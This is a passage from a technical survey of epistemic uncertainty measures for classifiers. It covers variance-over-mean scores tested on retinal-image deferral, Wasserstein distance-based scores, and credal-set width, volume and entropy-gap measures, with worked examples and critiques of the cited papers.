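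They also tested whether extra data of this kind helps. After training on a tenth of CIFAR-10, they found the class with the highest average epistemic variance and, as training continued, swapped in new images of that class. Its variance fell by 58 per cent, compared with an average of 37 per cent for the other classes. On FashionMNIST, where they began with 0.5 per cent of the data, the falls were 79 and 39 per cent. They did not do a comparison run with new images from a different class, so part of the larger fall may be due to the chosen class's variance being high to begin with.

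### Why unlikely classes score low

A probability between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so E[θₖ²] is at most μₖ, and therefore

Var(θₖ) ≤ μₖ(1 − μₖ)

If the mean predicted probability of a disease is 0.01, its epistemic variance cannot exceed 0.0099, even if one sample in a hundred gives the disease probability 1 and the others give it probability 0. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression. It has a large effect on two of the Dirichlets discussed earlier, (5, 5) and (9.9, 0.1). They have the same pseudo-count, but Var(θₖ) is 25 times smaller for the second (0.0009 versus 0.0227), while MI is only 2.5 times smaller.

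Low variance for an unlikely class is reasonable if the goal is to measure absolute error, since a probability near 0.01 is usually off by only a small amount. It is a problem if that class is dangerous. Fixed weights can make a dangerous class count for more in the overall score, but they cannot correct for a mean prediction that changes from one input to the next.

Suppression depends on the probability the model predicts for the input, which can be high even for a class that was rare in training. Toure and Stephens trained a four-class model on clothing images and cut one class to a tenth of its training examples. The mean prediction for that class fell only from 0.93 to 0.73, and its raw variance rose from 0.0014 to 0.0038.

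### Dividing the variance by the mean

Toure and Stephens's correction comes from a Taylor expansion of entropy around the mean prediction. Entropy in nats is a sum of terms −θₖ ln θₖ, one per class. The second derivative of each term is −1/θₖ, and there are no terms that mix two classes. To second order, then,

H(θ) ≈ H(μ) + (terms linear in θ − μ) − ½ Σ (θₖ − μₖ)²/μₖ

Averaging over Q removes the linear terms, because the average of θ − μ is zero, and turns each squared difference into a variance:

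E[H(θ)] ≈ H(μ) − ½ Σ Var(θₖ)/μₖ

MI is H(μ) minus the average entropy, so it is approximately the sum of the class-wise scores

Cₖ = Var(θₖ)/(2μₖ)

In the earlier example, the three ensemble members output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The class variances are 0.047, 0.047 and 0.020, so the third class appears less than half as uncertain as the others. Dividing each variance by twice its class mean (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) gives 0.058, 0.058 and 0.050, which are nearly equal. Their sum is 0.167 nats, or 0.240 bits, close to the exact MI of 0.227 bits.

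For a Dirichlet, the sum of the Cₖ equals (K − 1)/(2(α₀ + 1)), which does not depend on the mean. The sum therefore ranks Dirichlet predictions with the same number of classes in the same order as vacuity does, so the correction adds information beyond vacuity only when Q comes from samples.

The variance bound implies that Cₖ is at most (1 − μₖ)/2. As a class becomes unlikely, this upper bound approaches one half rather than zero. Toure and Stephens present this as the fix for boundary suppression, and describe each Cₖ as a share of MI. These two claims conflict in extreme cases. MI can be split exactly over classes, with class k contributing E[θₖ ln(θₖ/μₖ)]. If one sample in a hundred gives the class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, its exact share is 0.046 nats, while Cₖ is 0.495, more than ten times as large.

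Toure and Stephens mention the exact split but reject it because it also vanishes for unlikely classes. So the high scores that Cₖ can give such classes come partly from approximation error. These scores may still be useful for finding dangerous inputs, but only empirical results can justify using them.

### Checking the approximation

The next term in the expansion involves the third central moment, m₃ₖ = E[(θₖ − μₖ)³], which measures how lopsided the samples are. Toure and Stephens divide its size by that of the second-order term to get a warning sign:

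ρₖ = |m₃ₖ| / (3 μₖ Var(θₖ))

Cₖ is treated as reliable when ρₖ is below 0.3, although this cutoff is a matter of tolerance. The score omits the third-order term because that term can make Cₖ negative.

The diagnostic detects the error for the Dirichlet with parameters (9.9, 0.1), where the sum of Cₖ is 0.045 nats, more than twice the MI of 0.019, and ρₖ for the unlikely class is 5.4. However, it misses errors when the samples are spread symmetrically, because the third moment is then zero. For the uniform coin, the sum is 0.167 nats and MI is 0.193. For the two-point coin, ρₖ is zero even though the sum is 0.500 and MI is 0.693, an error of 28 per cent.

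The sum of the Cₖ also follows MI less closely when there are many classes. The sum can reach (K − 1)/2, while MI cannot exceed ln K. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, these limits are 49.5 and 4.6 nats. Toure and Stephens found that the sum on this dataset was 1.17 times MI for one model and 1.89 times for another. They suggest summing over only the most probable classes, or weighting each Cₖ by μₖ. The weighting cancels the division by the mean, so the score becomes half the summed variance and has the same boundary suppression.

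### Deferring retinal images to a doctor

Toure and Stephens's main experiment concerns diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from three public datasets and sorted them into four grades. They treated Grade 0 (no disease, 70 per cent of the photographs) and Grade 1 (mild, 7 per cent) as safe, and Grade 2 (moderate, 16 per cent) and Grade 3 (severe, 6 per cent) as critical because patients with these grades need treatment. No patient appeared in both the training images and the 7,948 test images.

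Toure and Stephens used a Bayesian neural network and drew 30 samples of its weights for each image. The network classified 79 per cent of images correctly, but it identified almost none of the mild cases and only 28 per cent of the severe ones.

A deferral policy ranks the images by a score and sends the highest-scoring ones to a doctor. The share that the system keeps is its coverage. At each level of coverage, Toure and Stephens computed the critical false-negative rate, which is the fraction of kept critical images that the system grades as safe. Their main measure, the area under the curve of this rate against coverage, averages the rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. They repeated the test with Q taken from Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which randomly switches off parts of an ordinary network on each of 30 passes, and from an ensemble of five networks.

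| Score used for deferral | Bayesian network | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Cₖ of a critical grade | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Sum of Cₖ over critical grades | 0.327 | 0.436 | 0.406 |
| Cross-boundary confusion | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| MI | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Sum of MI for each critical grade against the rest | 0.452 | 0.526 | – |
| Variance summed over all grades | 0.457 | 0.364 | – |
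| Entropy of the mean prediction | 0.604 | 0.249 | – |
| Largest variance of a critical grade | 0.606 | 0.424 | 0.408 |
| One minus the highest mean probability | 0.639 | 0.268 | – |
| Variance summed over critical grades | 0.650 | 0.463 | 0.447 |

With the Bayesian network, the largest critical Cₖ reduced the area by 35 per cent relative to MI and by 56 per cent relative to the summed critical variance. Raw variance did so badly because of boundary suppression. If the network confidently grades a severe case as healthy, both critical grades have tiny probabilities and therefore tiny variances, so the policy makes its worst possible error and keeps the image.

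The approximation worked fairly well in this test, where the sum of the Cₖ had a rank correlation of 0.998 with exact MI across the test images. But ρₖ was below 0.3 for only 63 per cent of severe cases, compared with 95 per cent of healthy ones, so Cₖ was least reliable for the severe grade, which mattered most.

The gain in missed cases is much smaller than the gain in area. Without deferral, the network graded 655 of the 1,777 critical test images as healthy, or 37 per cent. When the system defers a fifth of all images, the rate is 30 per cent for the largest critical Cₖ, 34 per cent for MI and 40 per cent for entropy. These rates count only the critical images that the system keeps, so they rise when a policy sends a doctor critical images that the network would have graded correctly. This is why entropy has a higher rate than no deferral, although it misses fewer cases. Multiplying each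 rate by the number of critical images kept gives about 390 missed cases for Cₖ, 401 for MI and 413 for entropy. Cₖ sends fewer critical images to a doctor and misses slightly fewer, but a hospital that cares mainly about missed patients would see little difference between the three scores.

Toure and Stephens also grouped the grades into safe and critical and calculated ordinary MI for the two groups. This score did about as well as the best Cₖ policy, with an area of 0.284 against 0.285. They left it out of the main comparison because it was not part of their framework and sometimes produced undefined values when a probability was close to 0 or 1. The undefined values look like a fixable numerical problem, since p ln p tends to zero as p does. The near-tie suggests that the improvement over MI for all the grades came more from focusing on the distinction between safe and critical than from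 dividing by the mean.

Toure and Stephens also use the Cₖ to tell errors apart. Severe cases graded as healthy and severe cases graded as moderate had nearly the same average MI, 0.024 and 0.027 nats, but Grade 2 had the largest Cₖ in the first group and Grade 0 had the largest in the second. This difference might help engineers decide what training data to collect. It is less useful for spotting a missed case, because Grade 2 also had the largest average Cₖ among healthy images that the network graded correctly.

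### Changing the source of Q

With MC dropout, the best Cₖ policy fell to fifth place, tied with MI. Cross-boundary epistemic confusion, a score that Toure and Stephens designed for cases where Cₖ is unreliable, ranked first. For each pair of a safe grade i and a critical grade j, it multiplies √(CᵢCⱼ) by the strength of the negative correlation between their probabilities across samples, then sums over the pairs. A pair counts only if the samples that raise one grade's probability tend to lower the other's, as when the samples are split between healthy and moderate.

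Toure and Stephens attribute the change in ranking to skewness. Under dropout, ρₖ was below 0.3 for only 22 per cent of severe cases. They recommend the largest critical Cₖ when ρₖ is low and cross-boundary confusion when it is high. The ensemble results do not fit this advice, because ρₖ was below 0.3 for 85 per cent of severe cases, yet cross-boundary confusion still performed best by a wide margin and MI beat the best Cₖ policy, at 0.354 against 0.390. The headline gain over MI therefore appeared with only one of the three sources of Q, although Cₖ beat the summed critical variance with all three.

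The source of Q mattered as much as the score. Plain entropy, which does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, had an area of 0.249 with the dropout network, better than any policy in the table had with the Bayesian network.

### Unfamiliar inputs and noisy labels

To detect unfamiliar inputs, Toure and Stephens summed Cₖ over all classes. With Bayesian networks trained on FashionMNIST and tested on Japanese characters, the AUROC was 0.735 for this sum, 0.724 for MI and 0.710 for summed variance. On the same two datasets, Sale and colleagues got 0.959 with variance using ensembles of convolutional networks, so AUROC differed far more between the models than between the scores.

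In a second test, networks trained to predict deaths among adults in intensive care had to recognize newborns as unfamiliar. The sum of the Cₖ reached 0.815, MI 0.802 and variance 0.778. With an ensemble, the three values were nearly equal, at 0.753, 0.752 and 0.750.

Toure and Stephens report that from adults to newborns, the average Cₖ rose 2.15-fold for survival but only 1.30-fold for death. They conclude that the shift affected the two classes differently. With two classes, however, the variances are always equal, since one probability is 1 minus the other. The two scores differ only because the means differ, so they cannot show separate amounts of ignorance about survival and death.

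Their last experiment tested whether randomness in the labels raises the epistemic scores. They replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the training labels with random ones, then divided the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty. They regard a ratio of 0 as perfect separation, which is debatable because noisy labels carry less information and should leave a model somewhat less sure of θ. When they trained whole networks as Bayesian models, the ratio stayed below 0.05 for both MI and the sum of the Cₖ, and the sum had the lower ratio in nine of ten conditions.

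The ratios were much higher with transfer learning, in which only a new final part of an already trained network is Bayesian. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 0.74 to 1.97, and MI did slightly better than the sum of the Cₖ. Toure and Stephens conclude that the training method caused the difference, but network size may also have contributed, because the transfer experiment used a much larger network than those trained from scratch. Still, the contrast is a reason to be careful with uncertainty estimates added to an already trained network.

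In the transfer experiments, the scale of a score also depended strongly on the approximation used. With the same frozen network and clean CIFAR-10 data, average MI was 0.0045 nats when the distribution over the final weights was restricted to a simpler (low-rank) form, and 0.039 nats when it was not. Toure and Stephens warn that a threshold set for one of these models must be recalibrated before it is used for the other.

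## Distance-based scores

MI and variance both compare first-order distributions with the mean prediction. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale and colleagues instead measure the distance from Q to the nearest belief that has no uncertainty of a given kind. For example, suppose someone's belief about a coin's bias is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. They would have no epistemic uncertainty if all the weight were on one value. Moving it all to 0.5 requires the smallest average shift, which is 0.1, so EU is 0.1.

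### Beliefs that lack uncertainty

A second-order distribution with no uncertainty puts all its weight on a single first-order distribution that makes one class certain, such as a coin that always lands heads. With K classes there are K such second-order distributions, and total uncertainty (TU) is the distance from Q to the nearest one.

Under a belief with no aleatoric uncertainty, the outcome is certain to be fixed, though which outcome it is may be uncertain. Such a belief divides all its weight, in any proportions, among the K distributions that give a single outcome probability 1, as the two-point belief does. AU is the distance from Q to the nearest such belief.

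A belief with no epistemic uncertainty puts all its weight on a single first-order distribution, however random that distribution is. The belief about the tested fair coin is an example. Distance-based scores define EU as the distance from Q to the nearest such belief.

The K beliefs with no uncertainty have neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty, so they belong to all three reference sets. The distance to a set is never greater than the distance to one of its subsets, so neither AU nor EU can exceed TU.

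### Moving weight between distributions

Sale and colleagues measure how far apart two second-order distributions are with the Wasserstein distance. A transport plan turns one distribution into the other by specifying how much weight moves from each place to each other place. Each plan has a total, which is the sum of each weight times the distance it moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total among all such plans. The distance between the centred interval and the shifted interval is 0.15, because all of the weight moves 0.15 to the right.

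Such a plan needs a distance between one θ and another, which Sale and colleagues construct in the same way one level down. They set the distance between any two different classes to 1, so the cost of turning one list of class probabilities into another is the amount of probability that changes class. To get from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), one leaves the overlap of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 where it is and moves the remaining 0.5 from the first class to the second. The cost of 0.5 is the total variation distance between the two lists. In general,

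1 − Σ min(θₖ, θ′ₖ) = ½ Σ |θₖ − θ′ₖ|

### The formulas

Finding the cheapest plan is often a hard optimisation problem, but it is easy when all the weight must end up on a single distribution q. Only one plan does that, and its cost is the average total variation distance from θ to q. If q is the certain outcome k, the distance from θ is 1 − θₖ, which averages to 1 − μₖ. The nearest certain outcome is the class with the highest mean probability, so

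TU = 1 − max μₖ

For AU, the weight may end up on several certain outcomes in any proportions. Each θ can therefore go to the outcome nearest to it, at a cost of 1 − max θₖ, which gives

AU = 1 − E[max θₖ]

For EU, q can be any first-order distribution, and the score uses whichever is closest on average:

EU = min over q of E[ ½ Σ |θₖ − qₖ| ]

TU is the probability of error when predicting the most probable class under the mean prediction. AU is the average probability of error when θ is known before predicting the class. EU is the average total variation distance between θ and the best single forecast of it.

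All three scores have a maximum of (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) rescales them to run from 0 to 1. EU reaches its maximum only when Q gives equal probability to each of the K distributions that make one class certain, and AU is then zero. AU can also be zero when EU is below its maximum, so Sale and colleagues are mistaken when they state that EU is at its maximum whenever AU is zero. For example, if someone gives a 90 per cent probability to a coin having two heads and 10 per cent to it having two tails, AU is zero and EU is 0.1, below the two-class maximum of 0.5.

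### The coin beliefs

With two classes, the best q is a median of θ, because if more of Q's weight lay above q than below it, raising q slightly would shorten more distances than it lengthened. EU is then the average distance between θ and its median.

| Belief | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Two-point | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Centred interval | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
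| Shifted interval | 0.350 | 0.344 | 0.100 |

The two intervals have the same EU because the median shifts with the interval. The two-point belief again scores higher than the uniform one, but only by a factor of 2, compared with 3 for variance and 3.6 for MI.

### The parts need not add up

In the first three rows of the table, AU and EU add up to TU because the mean and median are both one half. The larger of θ and 1 − θ is always ½ + |θ − ½|, so when the median is one half, AU equals ½ − EU. For the shifted interval, AU and EU add up to 0.444, well above the TU of 0.35.

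AU and EU can add up to more than TU, as they do for the interval from 0.6 to 1, one of Sale and colleagues' examples. Heads is the better bet for every bias in this interval, so learning the bias would never change the bet, and AU equals TU at 0.2. But the bias is still unknown, so EU is 0.1, as it is for the other intervals of this width.

AU and EU can also sum to less than TU. If Q puts weight 0.4 on a coin with two tails and 0.6 on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, AU is 0.06 and EU is 0.36, which sum to 0.42, while TU is 0.46.

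One therefore cannot calculate EU by subtracting AU from TU, as one can with MI, or report it as a share of the total. The difference between TU and AU measures how much learning θ would reduce the chance of a wrong bet. For the shifted interval this is only 0.006, because the best bet changes only if θ turns out to be below one half, and tails is then only slightly better. Non-additivity is a flaw only if AU and EU should sum to TU, and Wimmer and colleagues doubt that they should.

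### Spreads that leave the score unchanged

EU can stay the same when Q becomes more dispersed. Suppose half of the weight is on θ = 0.2 and half on θ = 0.8. Any value between them is a median, and EU is 0.3. Splitting the weight at 0.2 equally between 0.1 and 0.3, and the weight at 0.8 equally between 0.7 and 0.9, is a mean-preserving spread. The distances from 0.5, which is still a median, are now 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so EU is still 0.3. But variance rises from 0.09 to 0.10, and MI from 0.278 to 0.325 bits.

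On each side of the median, the distance to it grows at a constant rate, so equal moves towards and away from the median on the same side cancel out. With two classes, a mean-preserving spread therefore raises EU only if it moves some probability mass across the median. Sale and colleagues prove that a mean-preserving spread never lowers EU, but their proof does not show that every such spread raises it.

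An ensemble that has split into two camps gets the same score whether the members of each camp agree closely or only on average. That may be acceptable if the main concern is the split itself. It is less acceptable if one outcome is rare and dangerous, because members of the same camp can give that outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, a threefold difference, without changing the score.

EU is suppressed near the boundary, much as variance is. Since EU cannot exceed TU, it can be at most 0.01 when the mean prediction gives one class a probability of 0.99. Of the two-class Dirichlets discussed earlier, (5, 5) has an EU of 0.123 and (9.9, 0.1) has one of 0.010, about 12 times smaller.

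### Computing EU for an ensemble

For a two-class ensemble, the score is the average distance of the members' probabilities from their median. If five networks assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90 to the positive class, the median is 0.70 and the average distance is 0.1.

With more classes, taking the median of each class separately does not work, because the medians need not sum to one. The three members that output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) have class medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to only 0.7. They would give a score of 0.217, which is too low. The correct score requires minimising over lists q that sum to one, a linear program that standard software can solve. Here the minimum is 0.267, and several choices of q attain it, including the third member's output and the mean prediction (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

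Wang and colleagues write the ensemble score as a sum over members instead of an average. This does not change how one ensemble ranks its inputs. But an ensemble of ten members would score about twice as high as one of five with the same amount of disagreement, so a threshold set for one would not suit the other.

### Computing EU for a Dirichlet distribution

For a Dirichlet, TU is 1 minus the largest αₖ/α₀. Sale and colleagues give no simple formula for AU, but one can estimate it from the average of the largest probability in each sample of θ.

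EU again requires minimising over q, but the problem reduces to a search for one number. Under a Dirichlet, each θₖ has a Beta distribution with parameters αₖ and α₀ − αₖ. Let Fₖ(qₖ) be the probability that θₖ is below qₖ. As qₖ increases, the average distance changes at the rate Fₖ(qₖ) − ½. At the best q, these rates must be equal for all classes, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one class to another would reduce the average distance. Each qₖ is therefore the u-quantile of its own Beta distribution, with the same u for every class.

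To find u, one starts with a guess and adds up the resulting qₖ. If they sum to more than one, u is too high, and if they sum to less, it is too low. Each check halves the range in which u can lie, so about 30 checks are enough. Sale and colleagues prove that the solution is unique. At the solution, their expression for the average distance simplifies to

EU = u − Σ μₖ Gₖ(qₖ)

where Gₖ(qₖ) is the probability that a Beta variable with parameters αₖ + 1 and α₀ − αₖ is below qₖ. Anyone writing code for this should know that the paper's appendix prints the second parameter as α₀, without subtracting αₖ.

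The uniform belief over three classes has parameters (1, 1, 1), so by symmetry each qₖ is 1/3. The probability u that θₖ is below 1/3 is 5/9, and Gₖ(1/3) is 7/27. EU is therefore 5/9 − 7/27 = 8/27, or about 0.296.

### Tests against MI and variance

Sale and colleagues tested their scores only on worked examples. In benchmarks on trained networks, Wang and colleagues also compared the distance score with MI and summed variance. They trained each of their six models ten times and measured how well each score detected unfamiliar images. SeaShip is a set of ship photographs. The values are average AUROCs.

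| Training data | Unfamiliar data | MI | Variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip | Ships from other sources | 0.869 | 0.866 | 0.882 |
| SeaShip | Corrupted SeaShip images | 0.825 | 0.830 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.766 | 0.769 | 0.817 |
| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| FashionMNIST | SVHN | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.913 |
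| SVHN | FashionMNIST | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.977 |

The distance score has the highest or joint-highest average in every row. Its lead on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is large given that only the score changed. It has no advantage over MI for the networks trained on SVHN. For those trained on FashionMNIST and tested on CIFAR-10, MI did better in significance tests despite its lower average.

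Wang and colleagues also had the networks abstain on the inputs with the highest scores, and measured accuracy on the rest. The distance score usually did better in these comparisons too, but its advantage over MI, averaged over all abstention rates, was never more than 0.005.

The distance score may do better than variance because it counts disagreements in proportion to their size, while squaring makes small ones count for very little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the distance score does better because it captures how the predictions are dispersed geometrically. This does not explain its lead over variance, because the summed variance is the average squared straight-line distance from the mean prediction, which is also geometric.

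### MI as a near relative

Replacing total variation distance with KL divergence in the formula for EU gives MI. For any q,

E[KL(θ‖q)] = MI + KL(μ‖q)

The last term is zero when q is the mean prediction and positive otherwise, so the smallest possible value is MI. With squared Euclidean distance instead, the best q is again the mean, and the minimum is the summed variance. All three scores therefore measure the error from representing Q by the best single distribution, but they define that error differently.

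Sale and colleagues note that MI is still not strictly a distance score, because KL divergence is not a true distance. It can be infinite, and it depends on which distribution comes first. Alamri and colleagues point out that with KL(q‖θ) in place of KL(θ‖q), the best q is a geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. For two equally plausible coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.9, the ordinary mean is 0.7 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.75. With total variation distance, every value from 0.5 to 0.9 is equally good.

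KL divergence also fails with the other two reference sets, because KL(θ‖q) is infinite if q is a certain outcome and θ is not. TU and AU would therefore be infinite for most beliefs. The entropy-based measures instead compare predictions with the most random distribution, which is uniform over classes. The entropy of the mean prediction is log K minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so it is high when the two are close.

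### Making near-misses count less

Setting the distance between any two classes to 1 treats all confusions alike. Sale and colleagues mention that other distances are possible but work out only this case. Suppose a model's second-order distribution over the four grades of diabetic retinopathy puts half its mass on certainty in one grade and half on certainty in another. With all distances equal to 1, EU is 0.5 for any two grades. If the distance is instead the number of steps between grades, EU is 0.5 for moderate and severe, and 1.5 for healthy and severe.

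Counting steps might not suit a hospital, because confusing mild with moderate disease changes whether a patient gets treatment, while confusing moderate with severe does not. Placing the four grades at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on a line would widen the gap between mild and moderate. EU would then be 1.5 for a split between those two grades and still 0.5 for a split between moderate and severe.

The formulas above do not hold when the distances are unequal. TU becomes the expected distance between the true class and the best single guess, and the upper limit of (K − 1)/K no longer applies. The distance between two first-order distributions is still easy to compute if the outcomes lie on a line. *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) gives the standard formula, which matches the two distributions quantile by quantile and averages the gaps. The same construction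 works for numerical outcomes. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies it to returns in reinforcement learning, but squares the distances, so a gap half as wide counts a quarter as much.

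## Credal sets: width, volume and entropy range

All the scores so far depend on how Q weights first-order distributions. A credal set drops the weights, which is useful for anyone who distrusts them, for instance because five networks are hardly a representative sample of hypotheses. But a distribution is either in the set or out of it, so the scores depend heavily on where the boundary lies.

### Turning Q into a set

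The simplest credal set for an ensemble is the convex hull of the members' outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If five networks assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90 to the positive class, the hull is the interval [0.55, 0.90].

Wang and colleagues used a looser construction in their comparison of sets and distributions. They took the lowest and highest probability that any member gave to each class, and included every first-order distribution within those limits. With more than two classes, this box can be much larger than the hull. Suppose four members output (0.4, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25), (0.1, 0.4, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.25, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.1, 0.4). Each pair is 0.3 apart in total variation distance. But the box also contains (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4), which are 0.6 apart, and no mixture of the members can produce either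 one.

A Dirichlet needs a different approach, because its density is positive wherever all the class probabilities are positive. Without a cut, its credal set contains every possible first-order distribution, whether α₀ is 2 or 2 million. One way to make a cut is to choose a share of Q's mass, such as 90 per cent, and keep the highest-density region, which is the smallest region that holds this share. If the region is in several pieces, its convex hull fills the gaps. With two classes, the resulting intervals have these widths:

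| Parameters | Mean | No cut | 90% region | 99% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| (50, 50) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With a cut, more evidence gives a narrower set, as it should. Boundary suppression also reappears, since the set for (9.9, 0.1) is far narrower than the set for (5, 5).

Changing the chosen share can reverse the ranking of two beliefs. Suppose Q puts 95 per cent of its weight on θ = 0.5 and 2.5 per cent on each of 0.1 and 0.9. Its 90 per cent region is a single point, with width 0, but its 99 per cent region contains all three points and has width 0.8. A uniform belief on [0.3, 0.7] has widths of 0.36 and about 0.40, so it is more uncertain than Q at 90 per cent but less uncertain at 99 per cent.

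### Credal width

With two classes, credal width is the upper probability of a class minus its lower probability. The table gives the width for the four beliefs about a coin, using the full range of each. It also gives the entropy gap, which is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

| Belief | Credal set | Width | Entropy gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | [0, 1] | 1.0 | 1.000 |
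| Two-point | [0, 1] | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Centred interval | [0.3, 0.7] | 0.4 | 0.119 |
| Shifted interval | [0.45, 0.85] | 0.4 | 0.390 |

The uniform and two-point beliefs have the same credal set, so any credal score is equal for both. Someone who thinks the two differ in epistemic uncertainty has a reason to keep the weights.

Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, combine width with measures of TU and AU for two classes. If the probability of heads lies between a and b, a bet on heads loses with probability at most 1 − a, and a bet on tails with probability at most b. TU is the smaller of these two bounds. AU is the smaller of a and 1 − b, which is the chance of losing the best bet under the most favourable bias in the set. The difference between TU and AU is always the width, b − a. The shifted interval has a TU of 0.55,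 of which 0.15 is AU and 0.40 is EU. Complete ignorance has a TU of 1, twice that of a coin known to be fair.

For any number of classes, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, propose half the largest total variation distance between two members of the set:

EU = ½ max ( ½ Σ |θₖ − θ′ₖ| )

where the maximum is over all pairs θ and θ′ in the set. Their TU is the worst-case distance from the set to the nearest certain outcome. Two members can be at most twice as far apart as the worse of them is from that outcome, so halving the distance ensures that EU never exceeds TU.

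The largest distance between two points in the convex hull always occurs between two of the original ensemble outputs, so only those pairs need checking. For M outputs over K classes, this takes M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, and the computation grows as M²K. For example, three members might output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The first two are 0.5 apart and the third is 0.4 from each of them, so the width is 0.5 and the score is 0.25.

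With two classes, half the width is the largest possible error from forecasting the midpoint. This interpretation fails with more classes. No single forecast is within 0.25 of all three members above, because even the best forecast's average distance from them is 0.267, as calculated earlier for the distance score.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, approached the same quantity through events. An event is any group of classes, such as "moderate or severe", and has its own upper and lower probability. Their Maximum Mean Imprecision, in its total variation form, is the largest difference between the two over all events. They describe the computation as a search through 2^K events for K classes, which is infeasible for 100 classes because there are about 10³⁰ events. González-García and colleagues prove that for a credal set this largest difference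 equals the credal width, so with ten ensemble members one can compare 45 pairs instead. For a set spanned by two distributions, *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) shows that Maximum Mean Imprecision is the distance between them.

Chau and colleagues also give an upper bound that is faster to compute. It equals 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the individual classes. The bound is exact for the three-member example, at 1 − (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5. For the four members used to compare the box with the hull, it gives 0.6, double the hull's true width. Comparing pairs takes little compute for a small ensemble, so the bound is most useful when a model outputs only a range for each class.

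Width can fail to reflect greater uncertainty, however it is computed. If one member is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, the width is 1. It stays at 1 if eight more members are certain of eight other classes, although far less is then known about the image.

### Volume

Volume is an alternative to width that measures the whole set rather than only its longest extent. For two classes, volume is the length of the interval, so it equals width. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?*, show that volume is not a good measure when there are more than two classes.

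With three classes, a credal set is a region of a triangle and its volume is an area. If the third ensemble member in the example changes its output to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), all three outputs lie on a line and the area is zero, even though the first two members still disagree as much as before. M outputs span at most M − 1 dimensions, while distributions over K classes span K − 1, so the volume is zero for every input when an ensemble has fewer members than classes. Five networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would therefore always have zero epistemic uncertainty by this measure.

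Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier consider measuring flat sets in their own dimension, using length for segments and area for triangles. A triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.1 would then score 0.025, but its base alone would score 0.5. Shrinking the credal set from the triangle to its base would therefore raise the score twentyfold, even though it rules out most of the plausible distributions.

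As the number of classes grows, most of a set's volume concentrates near its boundary, so volume also becomes very sensitive to where the boundary lies. With 100 classes, shrinking a set by 1 per cent in every direction reduces its width by 1 per cent and its volume by 63 per cent. This is a serious defect because the boundary usually depends on a fairly arbitrary choice, such as the share of Q's mass to keep.

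### The gap between highest and lowest entropy

The entropy gap is an older and more popular score. Its usual justification is that the highest entropy in the set measures TU and the lowest measures AU, so the difference should be EU. For an ensemble, one of the members always has the lowest entropy, but finding the highest requires an iterative search over their mixtures. In the three-member example, the lowest entropy is 1.157 bits. One mixture of the members is the uniform distribution, which has an entropy of 1.585 bits, so the gap is 0.428 bits.

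Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that the entropy range measures uncertainty about how random the outcome is, not uncertainty about θ. Coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, are equally random, so entropy cannot distinguish them.

If three members each give 0.8 to a different class and 0.1 to the other two, any two of them are 0.7 apart, yet all three have an entropy of 0.922 bits. This set of three therefore has a wide spread but no entropy gap. A credal set must also contain their mixtures, including the uniform distribution, which raises the gap to 0.663 bits. The gap of a credal set is zero only if the set has a single member, because a mixture of two different distributions with equal entropy has a higher entropy. Code that compares only the three original members' entropies would wrongly report a gap of zero.

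Mixtures do not solve the problem entirely. The interval [0, 0.05] has a gap of 0.286 bits, more than twice that of the centred interval, which is eight times as wide. Moving an interval towards the boundary makes the outcome easier to predict but raises the entropy gap, as the two 0.4-wide intervals in the table show. The gap can also stay the same when the width changes. As Wang and colleagues note, every set that contains both the uniform distribution and a distribution that makes one outcome certain has the same gap. For a coin, [0, 0.5] and [0, 1] both have a gap of 1 bit.

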